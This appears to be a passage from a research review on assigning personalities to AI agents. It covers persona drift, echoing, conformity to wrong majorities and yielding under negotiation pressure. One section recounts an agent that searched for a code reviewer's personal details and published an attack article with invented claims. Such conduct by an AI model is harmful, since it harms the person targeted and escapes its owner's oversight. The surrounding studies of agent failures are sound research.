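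The agent's prompt set each Big Five trait to high or low at random. Participants took a short personality questionnaire, then worked with the agent in a shared live workspace to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Every ten seconds, the program called the agent, which could wait, send a message, edit the text, choose a picture or generate a new one. Only the participant could submit an advertisement. The pairs produced 7,266 advertisements, and other people rated the text, the image and how likely they were to click.

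On average, extraverted agents led to better text than introverted ones, so making an agent quieter had a small cost here. The effect of agreeableness depended on the partner. Ju and Aral tested 25 pairings of a human trait with an AI trait, looking for effects beyond those of the two traits separately. Three pairings clearly lowered the overall quality of the advertisements:

- extraverted people with conscientious agents, which had the largest effect
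- conscientious people with agreeable agents
- neurotic people with conscientious agents

Ju and Aral think these agents were too compliant. The agent efficiently carries out a determined person's plan, and neither of them questions whether the plan is good. If this is right, a conflict-averse agent is a poor partner for determined people, even though they are the most likely to appreciate it.

But their evidence for this explanation is weak. They had a language model label the chats with conscientious people, and it marked pushback in about 0.3 per cent of agreeable agents' messages and about 0.4 per cent of disagreeable agents' messages. A difference of one message in a thousand can hardly explain a drop in quality. The traits were also faint across the agents' messages as a whole, where agents assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. Agreeable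 agents asked for permission more often, though, which may matter more than open disagreement when two parties are editing the same advertisement.

Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on X, where users saw them nearly five million times. Advertisements made by neurotic people paired with neurotic agents got more clicks than expected, even after the researchers accounted for text and image ratings. The partners in these pairs also gave each other more instructions than expected, so neuroticism again did not make the agents meek.

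The researchers corrected for the number of pairings they tested, but they had not predicted which ones would matter, and they recommend repeating the experiment with a few chosen pairings. The experiment also used a 2024 model in a single short session. The general finding that an agent's personality can help one person and hinder another is more likely to hold for newer models than the specific list of good and bad pairings is.

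### SOUL.md and the matplotlib case

Ju and Aral's agents could edit an advertisement but not submit it. In February 2026, an agent without that restriction published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. He describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. OpenClaw keeps an agent's persona in a file named SOUL.md.

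MJ Rathbun had submitted a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The maintainers had also reserved the task for beginners to learn on, and they later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile. The agent looked through Shambaugh's record and searched for personal information about him. It then published an article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. In a second article, it advised readers to "fight back". It later published an apology.

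The agent's owner eventually released the SOUL.md file anonymously, and Shambaugh reprints it in full. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions. Under the heading "Don't stand down", it tells the agent not to let humans or AI intimidate it and to "push back when necessary". But it also says "Don't be an asshole", and it never mentions revenge or attacking anyone. Apart from the swearing and the flattery, it is closer to Keluskar and colleagues' neutral prompt than to their harsh one.

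Nobody knows whether the line about not standing down caused the attack. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75 per cent, that its owner directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5 per cent. The software developer Willison (2026) found it plausible that an OpenClaw agent would make such an attack unprompted, but pointed out that an owner could also easily tell one to do it.

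Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who wrote its persona. OpenClaw agents can rewrite their own SOUL.md files, and the standard version includes an invitation to do so. The owner claims not to know when "Don't stand down" was added or changed. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like a language model's writing. The owner also says the agent switched between models from several companies. Nobody can verify any of the owner's account.

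The agent's job gave it many chances to act on a combative persona. Its code had to get past a reviewer, who could close the request. According to Keluskar and colleagues' account, this kind of barrier should contain a hostile trait. But the agent also had a blog, which nobody reviewed. The owner said the agent had instructions to blog frequently, and that when it reported a comment on its work, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". With the same SOUL.md, an agent that could only submit code might have done nothing worse than write a rude comment.

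A developer could test how much the persona contributed by replaying the rejection many times, with and without the lines about standing down, in a copy of the project where the agent can't reach the public. The developer would have to lock the file during the test, or the agent could rewrite its persona between runs.

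## How well an assigned trait holds over a long conversation

An agent's persona can fade during a single conversation even if the file that contains it doesn't change. A shy agent may hesitate in its first few messages but sound like an ordinary assistant by the twentieth. This is called persona drift, and it matters most when an agent has to stay in character for a long time, such as when it plays a patient in an hour of therapy practice.

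### Asking the same questions again

To measure drift, researchers ask an agent the same questions at several points in a conversation and compare the answers. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, did this with simulated clients who wanted to talk about subjects such as money, legal trouble or relationships. Each client had an age, a job and an emotional state, as well as a low, medium or high level of expressiveness, self-disclosure and assertiveness. An anxious client with low levels of all three would be close to shy. The procedure works as follows:

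1. Before the conversation, ask the client what principles guide its decisions, how it copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates it at this stage of life.
2. Before a later turn, make a separate call to the same model, with the same system prompt and the conversation so far, and repeat the questions. The answers never enter the conversation, so they can't influence it.
3. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.
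4. Compare the embedding of each later answer with that of the first answer to the same question.

Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

> drift = 1 − (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of first list × length of later list)

Suppose a researcher asks the shy furniture buyer how it copes with stress. Before the talks, it says it goes quiet and puts off the phone call. At turn 5, it says it would rather write than call. At turn 10, it says it breaks the problem into steps and contacts the supplier. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, but suppose the embeddings of these three answers are (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 5). Each has a length of 5, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

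> turn 5: 1 − (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 1 − 0.96 = 0.04
>
> turn 10: 1 − (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) ÷ (5 × 5) = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40

The buyer drifts very little by turn 5 but a great deal by turn 10. The score compares the buyer with its own first answer, not with its prompt, so a buyer that was told to be shy but acted boldly throughout would score close to 0.

The answers are also self-reports, so a low drift score doesn't show that an agent still acts shy. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by the same group in which models still answered direct questions in character while their behaviour in open conversation drifted.

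Luo and Laban used the score to test a different way of showing agents the conversation. Every message given to a chat model is labelled as the user's or the assistant's. If two agents receive the same labelled transcript, the labels will be wrong for one of them. Luo and Laban's program stores who said what and relabels the history for each agent, so that it can tell its own words from its partner's. They compared the two formats using 50 personas, with three conversations per persona of up to 20 messages each.

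Relabelling reduced drift by 0.024 to 0.042 on the questions about principles and stress in GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. It made a clear difference on the motivation question only in GPT-4o mini. The largest effect, 0.75 standard deviations, was on GPT-4o mini's answers about stress, the question closest to shyness. Relabelling also prevented echoing, in which an agent takes on its partner's role.

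### Drift within eight rounds

Luo and Laban based their procedure on a well-known early experiment. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a model, each with a different system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a probe question and scored the new answer.

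Each of the 100 system prompts came with a short program that scored answers from 0 to 1. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. For a prompt telling the agent to be joyful, the probe question was about the agent's most disappointing experience, and the program measured how positive the answer sounded.

In 200 conversations, Llama 2 Chat 70B followed its own prompt less and less as the conversations went on, and it began to follow its partner's prompt. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models were very old by late 2026, but researchers still cite the finding that drift can appear within eight rounds.

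Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as the cause. When a model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add to 1. The system prompt's share of attention can shrink as the conversation grows. In Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share stayed nearly constant while the agent wrote a message, then dropped sharply by the agent's next turn. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen steadily with every new token, whoever wrote it. In a simplified mathematical model, the agent's own text stays close to the material in its prompt, while its partner's text introduces new material.

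As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that drift and attention decay occur together. The measurements they plot come from a single attention head, one of the many parts of a model that assign attention weights, and from a much smaller model than the one whose drift they measured.

The researchers then tried increasing the prompt's share of attention directly. Their method replaces the share, π, with π to the power of *k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* at 0.5, a share of 16 per cent becomes 40 per cent. This balanced following the prompt with general performance better than two other methods, one of which was repeating the prompt. The result makes attention decay a more plausible cause of the drift, but extra attention could help even if the drift had another cause.

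Some later work supports the explanation. Leins and colleagues cite Robinette and colleagues, who found that models of several designs follow instructions less well as conversations get longer. They also cite Patel and colleagues, who argue that the attention mechanism has no way to strengthen its focus on a task as distracting material accumulates. Dongre and colleagues, however, reported that drift levels off. Leins and colleagues found no levelling off in 28 turns, but they point out that they compared each agent with its own earlier behaviour, while Dongre and colleagues compared models with an outside standard for pursuing a goal.

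The subject of a conversation can matter as much as its length in how well a model keeps to its persona. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of Llama 3.1 8B's lines that fitted its persona in conversations of different lengths. When the model played a therapy patient, the share fell from 74 per cent in conversations of 10 lines to 57 per cent in those of 60. When it played someone chatting to a stranger, the share rose from 49 to 71 per cent. These results fit the finding by Lu and colleagues that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the latest message.

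### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the model to drift less. Besides the patient and the chat partner, they used a student with a preferred way of learning. They measured consistency in three ways:

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that fit the persona. A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads each line on its own, next to the persona.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that don't contradict anything the agent said earlier.
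- **Question-and-answer consistency** comes from five multiple-choice questions about the persona, which the agent answers at every point in the conversation. It is the share of answers that match the prompt.

Line-to-line consistency can rise while a persona is fading, because out-of-character lines tend to be consistent with one another. If a shy agent becomes confident and stays that way, each new line contradicts the prompt but is consistent with more of the agent's recent lines. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used prompt-to-line consistency for training. On the patients' lines, the judge agreed with human raters 88 per cent of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 75 per cent of the time.

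The model first learned to imitate about 39,000 lines of simulated dialogue. It then had new conversations in which the judge scored each of its lines, and training made high-scoring lines more likely. This is reinforcement learning, called "multi-turn" because the model learns from whole conversations rather than single replies. The researchers compared this method with imitation alone and with a method that learns from stored lines labelled good or bad. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency, where 1 is perfect.

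| Role | Before training | Imitation only | Labelled lines | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

Reinforcement learning cut the patient's inconsistent lines by 72 per cent and those of the other two roles by more than 90 per cent, but imitation worked just as well for the chat partner. The patient's consistency after training still fell from 0.95 in conversations of 10 lines to 0.88 in those of 60, about half the drop seen before training.

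The same judge supplied the training rewards and graded the trained model, so the model may partly have learned to write what that judge scores highly. A different judge, GPT-4o mini, rated the trained patient at 40 per cent for adapting to the conversation, compared with 72 per cent for the chat partner and 75 per cent for the student. Without a rating from before the training, it's impossible to know whether the training made the patient less adaptable.

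A perfect consistency score can mean little for a shy agent, as one of the study's sample patients shows. Casey, a 19-year-old student with social anxiety, avoids giving opinions, apologises often and struggles to make decisions. All five of Casey's replies in a conversation with a therapist count as consistent, for a score of 1.0. Casey hedges in every one, with phrases such as "I think maybe" and "I don't know, I guess".

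But Casey also answers every question at length. Casey describes conflicts with a partner, traces them to dismissive parents, and concludes that the need for validation is putting pressure on the relationship. A person with Casey's profile might need several sessions to say this much. Casey also never apologises, although the judge counts the remark about pressure as an apology.

The judge reads one line at a time, so it can detect hesitant wording but not what a shy patient would have left out. An agent can get full marks by hesitating in every line, even if it tells the therapist everything. Training a model on these scores therefore doesn't reward it for holding anything back.

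### Loss, exaggeration and reasonable change

Another sample patient, Henry, lost marks for opening up, a change that a therapist would welcome. Henry is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and considers talking about them a waste of time. He deflects the therapist's first questions, but after the fifth he admits he is afraid of being exposed as less "put together" than he pretends to be. The judge marked this line as out of character, which lowered Henry's score to 0.8.

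Henry's prompt describes how he usually behaves, and a reserved man may still open up after persistent questioning. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. They were trying to prevent unjustified ones, such as a simulated patient with depression suddenly recovering after a few kind words.

A trait can also become stronger than the developer intended. Suppose the furniture buyer has exchanged 30 messages with the same supplier and no longer behaves as it did at first. Its behaviour could have changed in any of these ways:

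| Change | The buyer after 30 messages | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | It demands a discount without hesitating, although the supplier is as curt as ever | It is just as bold with a stranger |
| Exaggeration | It apologises three times per message and no longer dares to ask for a delivery date | It is just as timid when the supplier is friendly |
| Reasonable change | It has relaxed with a supplier who has been friendly throughout | It hesitates again when a new salesperson takes over |

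Luo and Laban's drift score could be the same in all three cases, because it measures how far an answer has moved but not in which direction or why. This is a serious limitation when measuring shyness, which usually eases as people get to know each other. A buyer that is as nervous in message 30 as in message 1 has no drift, even though most shy people would be less nervous by then.

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) measure how distinct a persona is from others and, separately, how far the model has exaggerated it into a stereotype. They worry most about personas with an unexpected feature, such as a climate activist who supports nuclear energy, because models tend to drop such features in long conversations and give a more typical answer. A buyer agent that is shy on the phone but stubborn in writing might likewise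 become timid everywhere. This is a guess, because Chu and colleagues tested opinions from American surveys rather than personality traits, on models with only seven or eight billion parameters.

### Reminders during the conversation

Most developers can't retrain a model, but they can remind it of its persona. In September 2026, Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The agent played a student with moderate or severe symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, counting both speakers. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

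Some agents received their full persona again, while others received two sentences telling them to remember it. The program gave these reminders either at three fixed points or whenever an agent's score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first rating. In another version, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote the agent a specific instruction of two to four sentences, which could tell it to show more of one symptom or less of another. The program removed every reminder after one reply.

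Each group's average started between 26 and 28 points. The last column shows how much each kind of reminder slowed the decline after turn 8, when the first reminders were possible.

| Reminder | Timing | Median number | Final score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 5 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
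| Full persona | After drift | 4 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 3 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without reminders, the symptoms had almost disappeared by the end. Every kind of reminder helped, and the specific instructions helped by far the most. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, which had no significant effect on students with moderate symptoms. A short reminder might therefore do little for an agent that is only "a bit timid".

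Sending reminders only after the agent had drifted had no overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. In this experiment, the agent drifted so often that this approach sent more reminders than the schedule did. The effect of a reminder also wore off quickly. Scores fell by about 5 points between ratings without a reminder and barely changed with one, although the 5-point figure includes the steep drop at the start.

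That early drop accounts for most of the decline in the agents with specific instructions, because no agent received a reminder before turn 8. Some of the drop may not be drift. A student asked about the school day may mention the lost homework, the daydreaming and the fidgeting at once, then have fewer symptoms left to report. In that case, the specific instructions would have preserved an exaggerated first impression, because they used the first rating as their target. Leins and colleagues warn that their method can preserve an inaccurate portrayal in this way.

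The 87 per cent figure also needs some caution because the instructions came from the same 18 items that the judges used to measure success. The researchers didn't test specific instructions on a fixed schedule, so they can't separate the effect of the instructions' content from the effect of the timing or the extra model.

For the furniture buyer, a specific instruction might read, "You have just asked for a discount twice without hesitating. Hold back in your next reply." This would probably work, but it is a behavioural rule, so a researcher testing the effect of the word "shy" can't use it.

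### A persona missing from the system prompt

A trait can also vanish because the program has stopped sending it to the model. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a custom version of OpenClaw. In February 2026, Paul answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also denied that it could send messages on Discord, the chat service its user was writing from.

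Before this, the agent had received a series of "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt it to check whether anything needs doing. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these repetitive exchanges had gradually weakened the persona. But when the persona was in the system prompt at every turn, the agent passed all 46 tests, including an exact replay of the incident.

The fault was in the program, which included the persona when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one. The agent could still read the earlier conversation, in which it had been Paul, but its system prompt now described only a general assistant.

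Fraile Navarro deliberately reproduced the fault. A session failed if the agent answered a person with the code meant for heartbeats, didn't recognise that the user was writing to it, or treated Paul as someone else. None of the 20 sessions with the persona in every system prompt failed, but 37 of the 40 with it in only the first system prompt did. All 10 sessions with a single heartbeat failed, as did all those with 15 heartbeats, so the persona had not worn away gradually.

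Losing the persona from the system prompt didn't always cause a failure. When the agent had talked with a person instead of receiving a heartbeat, it stayed in character in all 20 sessions, so the conversation alone could sustain the persona for a while. Putting the persona back into the system prompt returned the agent to character in all 10 sessions where Fraile Navarro tried this.

Some agents seemed to recover without it. When the user objected that they were talking on Discord right then, 13 of the 37 failed sessions returned to normal conversation. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the persona in their system prompt. The other recovered agents identified themselves as Claude, and some explained that "Paul" was the bot's name. These counts use categories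 that Fraile Navarro revised after the raters disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

Fraile Navarro calls this latent identity reversion. The agent can still describe the persona, but it speaks as the default assistant. The experiments tested whether the agent spoke as Paul, not whether it kept a trait such as shyness. A shy agent in the same position might keep hesitating because its earlier messages were hesitant, and its user would have no reason to suspect that the trait instruction was gone.

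OpenClaw now sends the persona at every turn by default, though an older mode still behaves as Paul's program did. This kind of fault doesn't appear in a transcript. Fraile Navarro confirmed the fault by recording the system prompts the program sent to the model, which had 44,654 characters on the first turn and 27,478 on the second.

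## How other agents push an agent out of character

An agent can receive its full persona at every turn and still abandon it because of what another agent writes. Personas drift even in friendly conversations, but a partner that bargains hard, outvotes the agent or threatens to leave pushes it in a particular direction. An instruction to avoid conflict is meant for these situations, but models without one often give way too, so it is hard to tell how much the instruction contributes.

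### Echoing

Suppose the furniture buyer has haggled with the supplier for a while and then writes, "We can include delivery for you, and we look forward to your order." The buyer has started to speak as the supplier, which is different from giving in on the price. Researchers call this failure echoing. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it happens when a customer agent deals with a seller agent.

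Each agent had its own tools, goal and private scoring rule, and saw only the other's messages. The customer ran on 22 models or reasoning settings and the seller on three, which gave 66 configurations. In more than 2,500 conversations, the agents booked hotel rooms, sold cars, bought industrial supplies or, for comparison, played doctor and patient. GPT-4o then read each full conversation and decided whether either agent had spoken or acted in the other's role, which is called echoing. It agreed with human reviewers on 91 per cent of 150 conversations. Other judge models found more echoing. On one sample, GPT-4o found it in 28 per cent of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46 per cent, so the published rates may be too low.

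In the three sales settings, each model's average echoing rate fell between 5 and 70 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations whatever the product, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10 per cent. GPT-4o's rate was 58 per cent when it bought cars but 17 per cent when it bought industrial supplies. A low rate didn't require a large model, since the small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in only 11.5 per cent of conversations. Reasoning models averaged 32.8 per cent, only slightly below the 37.7 per cent for the others, and more reasoning effort made no difference.

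Most failures came after seven or more turns, with an average of 7.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the agent follows its instructions less closely as the conversation gets longer. But most of these conversations ended before the tenth turn, so the agents were often confirming the deal in the eighth. Either side could plausibly write a confirmation, because it repeats the agreed terms. In one example, the customer slips out of its role at this point, listing the room's features and asking whether it can assist with anything else. The stage of the deal may therefore matter as much as the length of the conversation.

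About 93 per cent of all conversations ended in a completed transaction. A developer who counts only completed deals would miss the echoing. The researchers looked for echoing only in successful conversations, so they can't rule out that it prevents some deals. Echoing doesn't always cost the agent money. In one car sale, the seller asked for $36,000 including a backup camera. The buyer, talking like a salesman, offered to "include the backup camera for you" and keep the total at $35,000, and the seller agreed.

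The researchers tried three levels of prompt, each adding to the one before:

- **Minimal.** The agent learns only its role, such as a customer agent booking a hotel room.
- **Behavioural.** It also learns to act as someone who needs a room and is comparing options for the best value.
- **Identity boundary.** It also learns that it represents only the customer and has no responsibility for the hotel's revenue.

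The longer prompts helped some models but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three versions of the hotel customer's prompt give the customer "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which a hotel clerk has. This wording may cause some of the echoing in that task.

Changing the format of the replies worked better. The agent had to fill in two fields, a short description of its own role and then its message, and the program passed on only the message. Echoing fell to 9 per cent in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers didn't test the format on the Gemini models, which had trouble using it with tools, so it is unknown whether it would help the model that echoed most.

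The study's agents had assigned roles but no assigned personalities, so applying its findings to traits is an inference. A shy buyer might pick up a brash supplier's manner just as a customer picks up a clerk's phrases, and a third field for temperament might prevent it. This failure would be harder to detect, because a shy buyer who writes one firm sentence may still be in character, whereas a customer who welcomes guests to the hotel is clearly out of role.

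### Conformity to a wrong majority

An agent can also keep its role and give up its answer. Tests of conformity follow the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had people judge the length of lines after hearing several actors agree on a wrong answer. With language models, the procedure is usually as follows:

1. The agent answers a question alone.
2. It receives the same question along with the answers of several other agents, who all agree on a wrong one.
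3. It answers again, and the researcher counts how often it abandons a correct answer.

In an early study, *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and put them in groups of five to discuss international politics. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. Of the agents that began a debate alone against four, 46 per cent changed their answer, and 88 per cent of those adopted the group's. Agents in a minority of two changed almost as often (44 per cent), although people find it much easier to hold out when they have even one ally. Some agents that spoke first had already changed their opinion after reading who would take part.

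The changes were in opinions, so they could reflect good arguments rather than pressure. The agents seldom lost their personas outright. Agents told to collaborate spoke as someone of another nationality in about one in 200 messages, compared with about one in 5,500 for agents told to debate and stand firm. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes debate as making agents less consistent.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, used questions with correct answers. Their benchmark, BenchForm, contains 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, and the tested agent answers after six others. Besides answering alone and answering after six correct agents, it faces three situations designed to mislead it. The researchers calculated:

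> conformity rate = questions right alone but wrong in the group ÷ questions right alone

An agent that gets 80 questions right alone and then misses 20 of them in the group has a rate of 25 per cent. The table gives averages for five large models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Situation | The others in earlier rounds | The others on the final question | Conformity rate |
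|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance | No earlier rounds | Wrong | 23.5% |
| Trust | Right | Wrong | 31.3% |
| Doubt | Wrong | Right | 47.2% |

The highest figure comes from the doubt situation, where the other agents are finally right and the agent fails by refusing to follow them, so it isn't conformity in the ordinary sense. The formula also counts any new mistake, even one that no other agent made, so a model that answers inconsistently will look more compliant than it is.

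BenchForm includes something close to a test of an assigned trait. Weng and colleagues replaced the usual system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", with prompts describing an independent thinker. The share of questions that Llama 3 70B answered correctly alone and in both the trust and doubt situations rose from 28.6 to 40.0 per cent, and the share for Qwen2 72B rose from 57.6 to 68.6 per cent. A few lines about character can therefore change how often a model keeps a correct answer. The experiment didn't include a timid character, and "think independently" is nearly an instruction for the task.

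Asking an agent why it changed its answer often fails to reveal the group's influence. When the researchers questioned the two models about cases where they had gone along with the group or been misled by it, Llama 3 70B acknowledged that influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260.

### Who is in the majority

The identity of the other agents matters too. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani tested 12 open-weight models against seven agents that all gave the same wrong answer. They counted a model as conforming only if it switched to that answer, a stricter measure than BenchForm's. Without group labels, the models conformed in 13.3 per cent of cases.

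The researchers then divided the participants into an in-group, which included the tested model, and an out-group. The two groups were AIs and humans, the model's own family and GPT models, or an arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green. In some runs, one ally gave the correct answer. The table shows conformity averaged across the three divisions.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
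|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The models followed their own group slightly more and the other group much less. The meaningless colours had the largest effect, reducing conformity to the other colour to 4.2 per cent. The exception was a wrong majority of humans, which the models followed about as often as an unlabelled one. The same kind of division affects people far more. Soffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which an in-group majority raised conformity from 32 to 58 per cent and an out-group majority lowered it to 8 per cent.

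Conformity rose when the model had an ally from the other group who contradicted the model's own group. In Asch's experiments, by contrast, one correct ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. When the models reasoned before answering, conformity without labels fell to 6.7 per cent, and the average difference in conformity between in-group and out-group majorities mostly disappeared.

These results affect how researchers should word trait instructions. The prompt "You are a timid member of the purchasing team" assigns a group as well as a trait, so if the agent then agrees with its colleagues more often, the word "team" may be the cause. The comparison prompt without the trait therefore needs the same group label.

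### How much disagreement it takes

Testing an agent against a unanimous majority can't show how much opposition it takes to make the agent give way. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told a model that it had earlier answered yes or no to a question, for example about green energy, and that a certain percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. The model then gave its final answer. They raised the percentage in steps from 0 to 100 and repeated every case 30 times.

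The share of changed answers followed an S-shaped curve, staying low under slight disagreement, rising steeply around a threshold and levelling off near 100 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually needed more than 70 per cent of its peers to disagree before it changed its answer half the time, while GPT-4o mini needed only 40 to 50 per cent. The threshold also depended on the question and the starting answer. Gemini gave up a positive attitude at 63 per cent disagreement but a negative one only at 93 per cent. On questions about values, moving from no to yes was easier than moving from yes to no.

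Both models are old, and neither had chosen the answer it was defending. The prompt also told them to take their peers' responses into account, which is already a hint to yield. But the curve is a good way to measure an assigned trait. If the furniture buyer normally changes its mind when 70 per cent of a meeting disagrees, an instruction to avoid conflict might lower the threshold to 50 per cent. A test in which everyone disagrees wouldn't show this change, because the buyer would give way with or without the instruction.

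### A teammate who threatens to leave

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that includes this kind of pressure and tests current models. In its conflict tasks, the agent and a teammate divide resources, and the agent's goal is to reach the split with the highest combined value. The teammate's lines come from a fixed script, so each model faces the same arguments. Judge models choose each next line by classifying the agent's last message.

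One task comes from a real negotiation over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The teammate says a sick grandfather needs the water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 asks about both sides' needs, then suggests the best possible split, worth 39 points. When the teammate threatens to walk away, Opus accepts the teammate's proposal, worth 37.

This was typical of the five frontier models, which also included Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. When they worked alone and could see both sides' needs, they found the best split in 100 per cent of runs. They found it in 84 per cent with a normal teammate, and in 14 per cent with one that pushed, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave. They asked about the teammate's needs in 99 per cent of the runs under pressure, so they had not overlooked them, but they then accepted the weaker offer in 81 per cent, compared with only 6 per cent with the normal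 teammate.

The table shows how the runs under pressure ended for six of the 18 models. "Held firm" means the model neither gave in nor reached the best split.

| Model | Best split | Held firm | Gave in | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28% | 4% | 68% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 6% | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 4% | 90% | 2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 41% | 8% | 51% | 4% |
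| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 40% | 53% | 9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30% | 46% | 24% | 17% |

Models that did better on the rest of the benchmark gave in more often. Models also gave in more often when they reasoned more, and Opus did so 96 per cent of the time at high effort. Wu and colleagues conclude that the qualities that make a model a good teammate elsewhere also make it too accommodating here.

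Accepting 37 points instead of holding out for 39 may be prudent rather than timid, because a walkout could have left both sides with nothing. The deals that frontier models reached under pressure were still worth 95 per cent of the best total on average, and the models that held firm more often also ended without a deal more often. The same frontier models resisted at least 93 per cent of the time when a teammate pushed for an unsafe shortcut, so they don't yield to every kind of pressure, but do yield when they lose little by it.

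### Separating the trait from the default

If a developer tells one of these models to avoid conflict and it accepts the pushy teammate's offer, that is weak evidence that the instruction worked, because the model would probably have accepted anyway. The conflict-avoidant persona that Jain and colleagues tested was also close to their baseline.

A short calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Imagine a transcript in which a frontier model gives in, with an even chance that its prompt contained the instruction. Assume that the instruction makes the model give in every time, which is the most favourable case. Without it, the rate is 81 per cent. The chance that the instruction was present is then:

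> 1 ÷ (1 + 0.81) ≈ 0.55

Seeing the model give in raises the chance that it was instructed to avoid conflict from 50 to only 55 per cent. The same observation is much more informative with a normal teammate, because the default model then accepts the weaker offer only 6 per cent of the time. Even if the instructed model accepts it just half the time, the chance rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.06), or about 89 per cent. Assigned conflict aversion is therefore easiest to detect in a mild disagreement in which the default model rarely gives in.

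An experiment to settle the question would keep the task, the model and the teammate's script the same and change only the trait instruction. It would need at least four versions of the prompt:

- no trait instruction
- an instruction to avoid conflict, such as "You find disagreements unpleasant"
- the opposite, such as "You are comfortable with disagreement"
- an unrelated trait of about the same length, such as "You are tidy and like a routine"

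The unrelated trait is necessary because assigning any personality can disturb an agent's choices, as Newsham and Prince found with their office schedules. Each version of the agent should face both the normal teammate and the pushy one many times. If the conflict-averse agent accepts the normal teammate's weaker offer in 40 per cent of runs and the tidy agent does so in 8 per cent, the conflict-averse instruction accounts for about 32 percentage points. If all four versions give in to the pushy teammate about 85 per cent of the time, the runs with that teammate can't show whether the instruction had any effect.

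Another useful test would be to make unsafe requests in a simulated setting. The default model nearly always refuses them, so if an agent approves a dangerous shortcut only when its prompt tells it to avoid conflict, the prompt has clearly changed its behaviour.

### Two models talking at length

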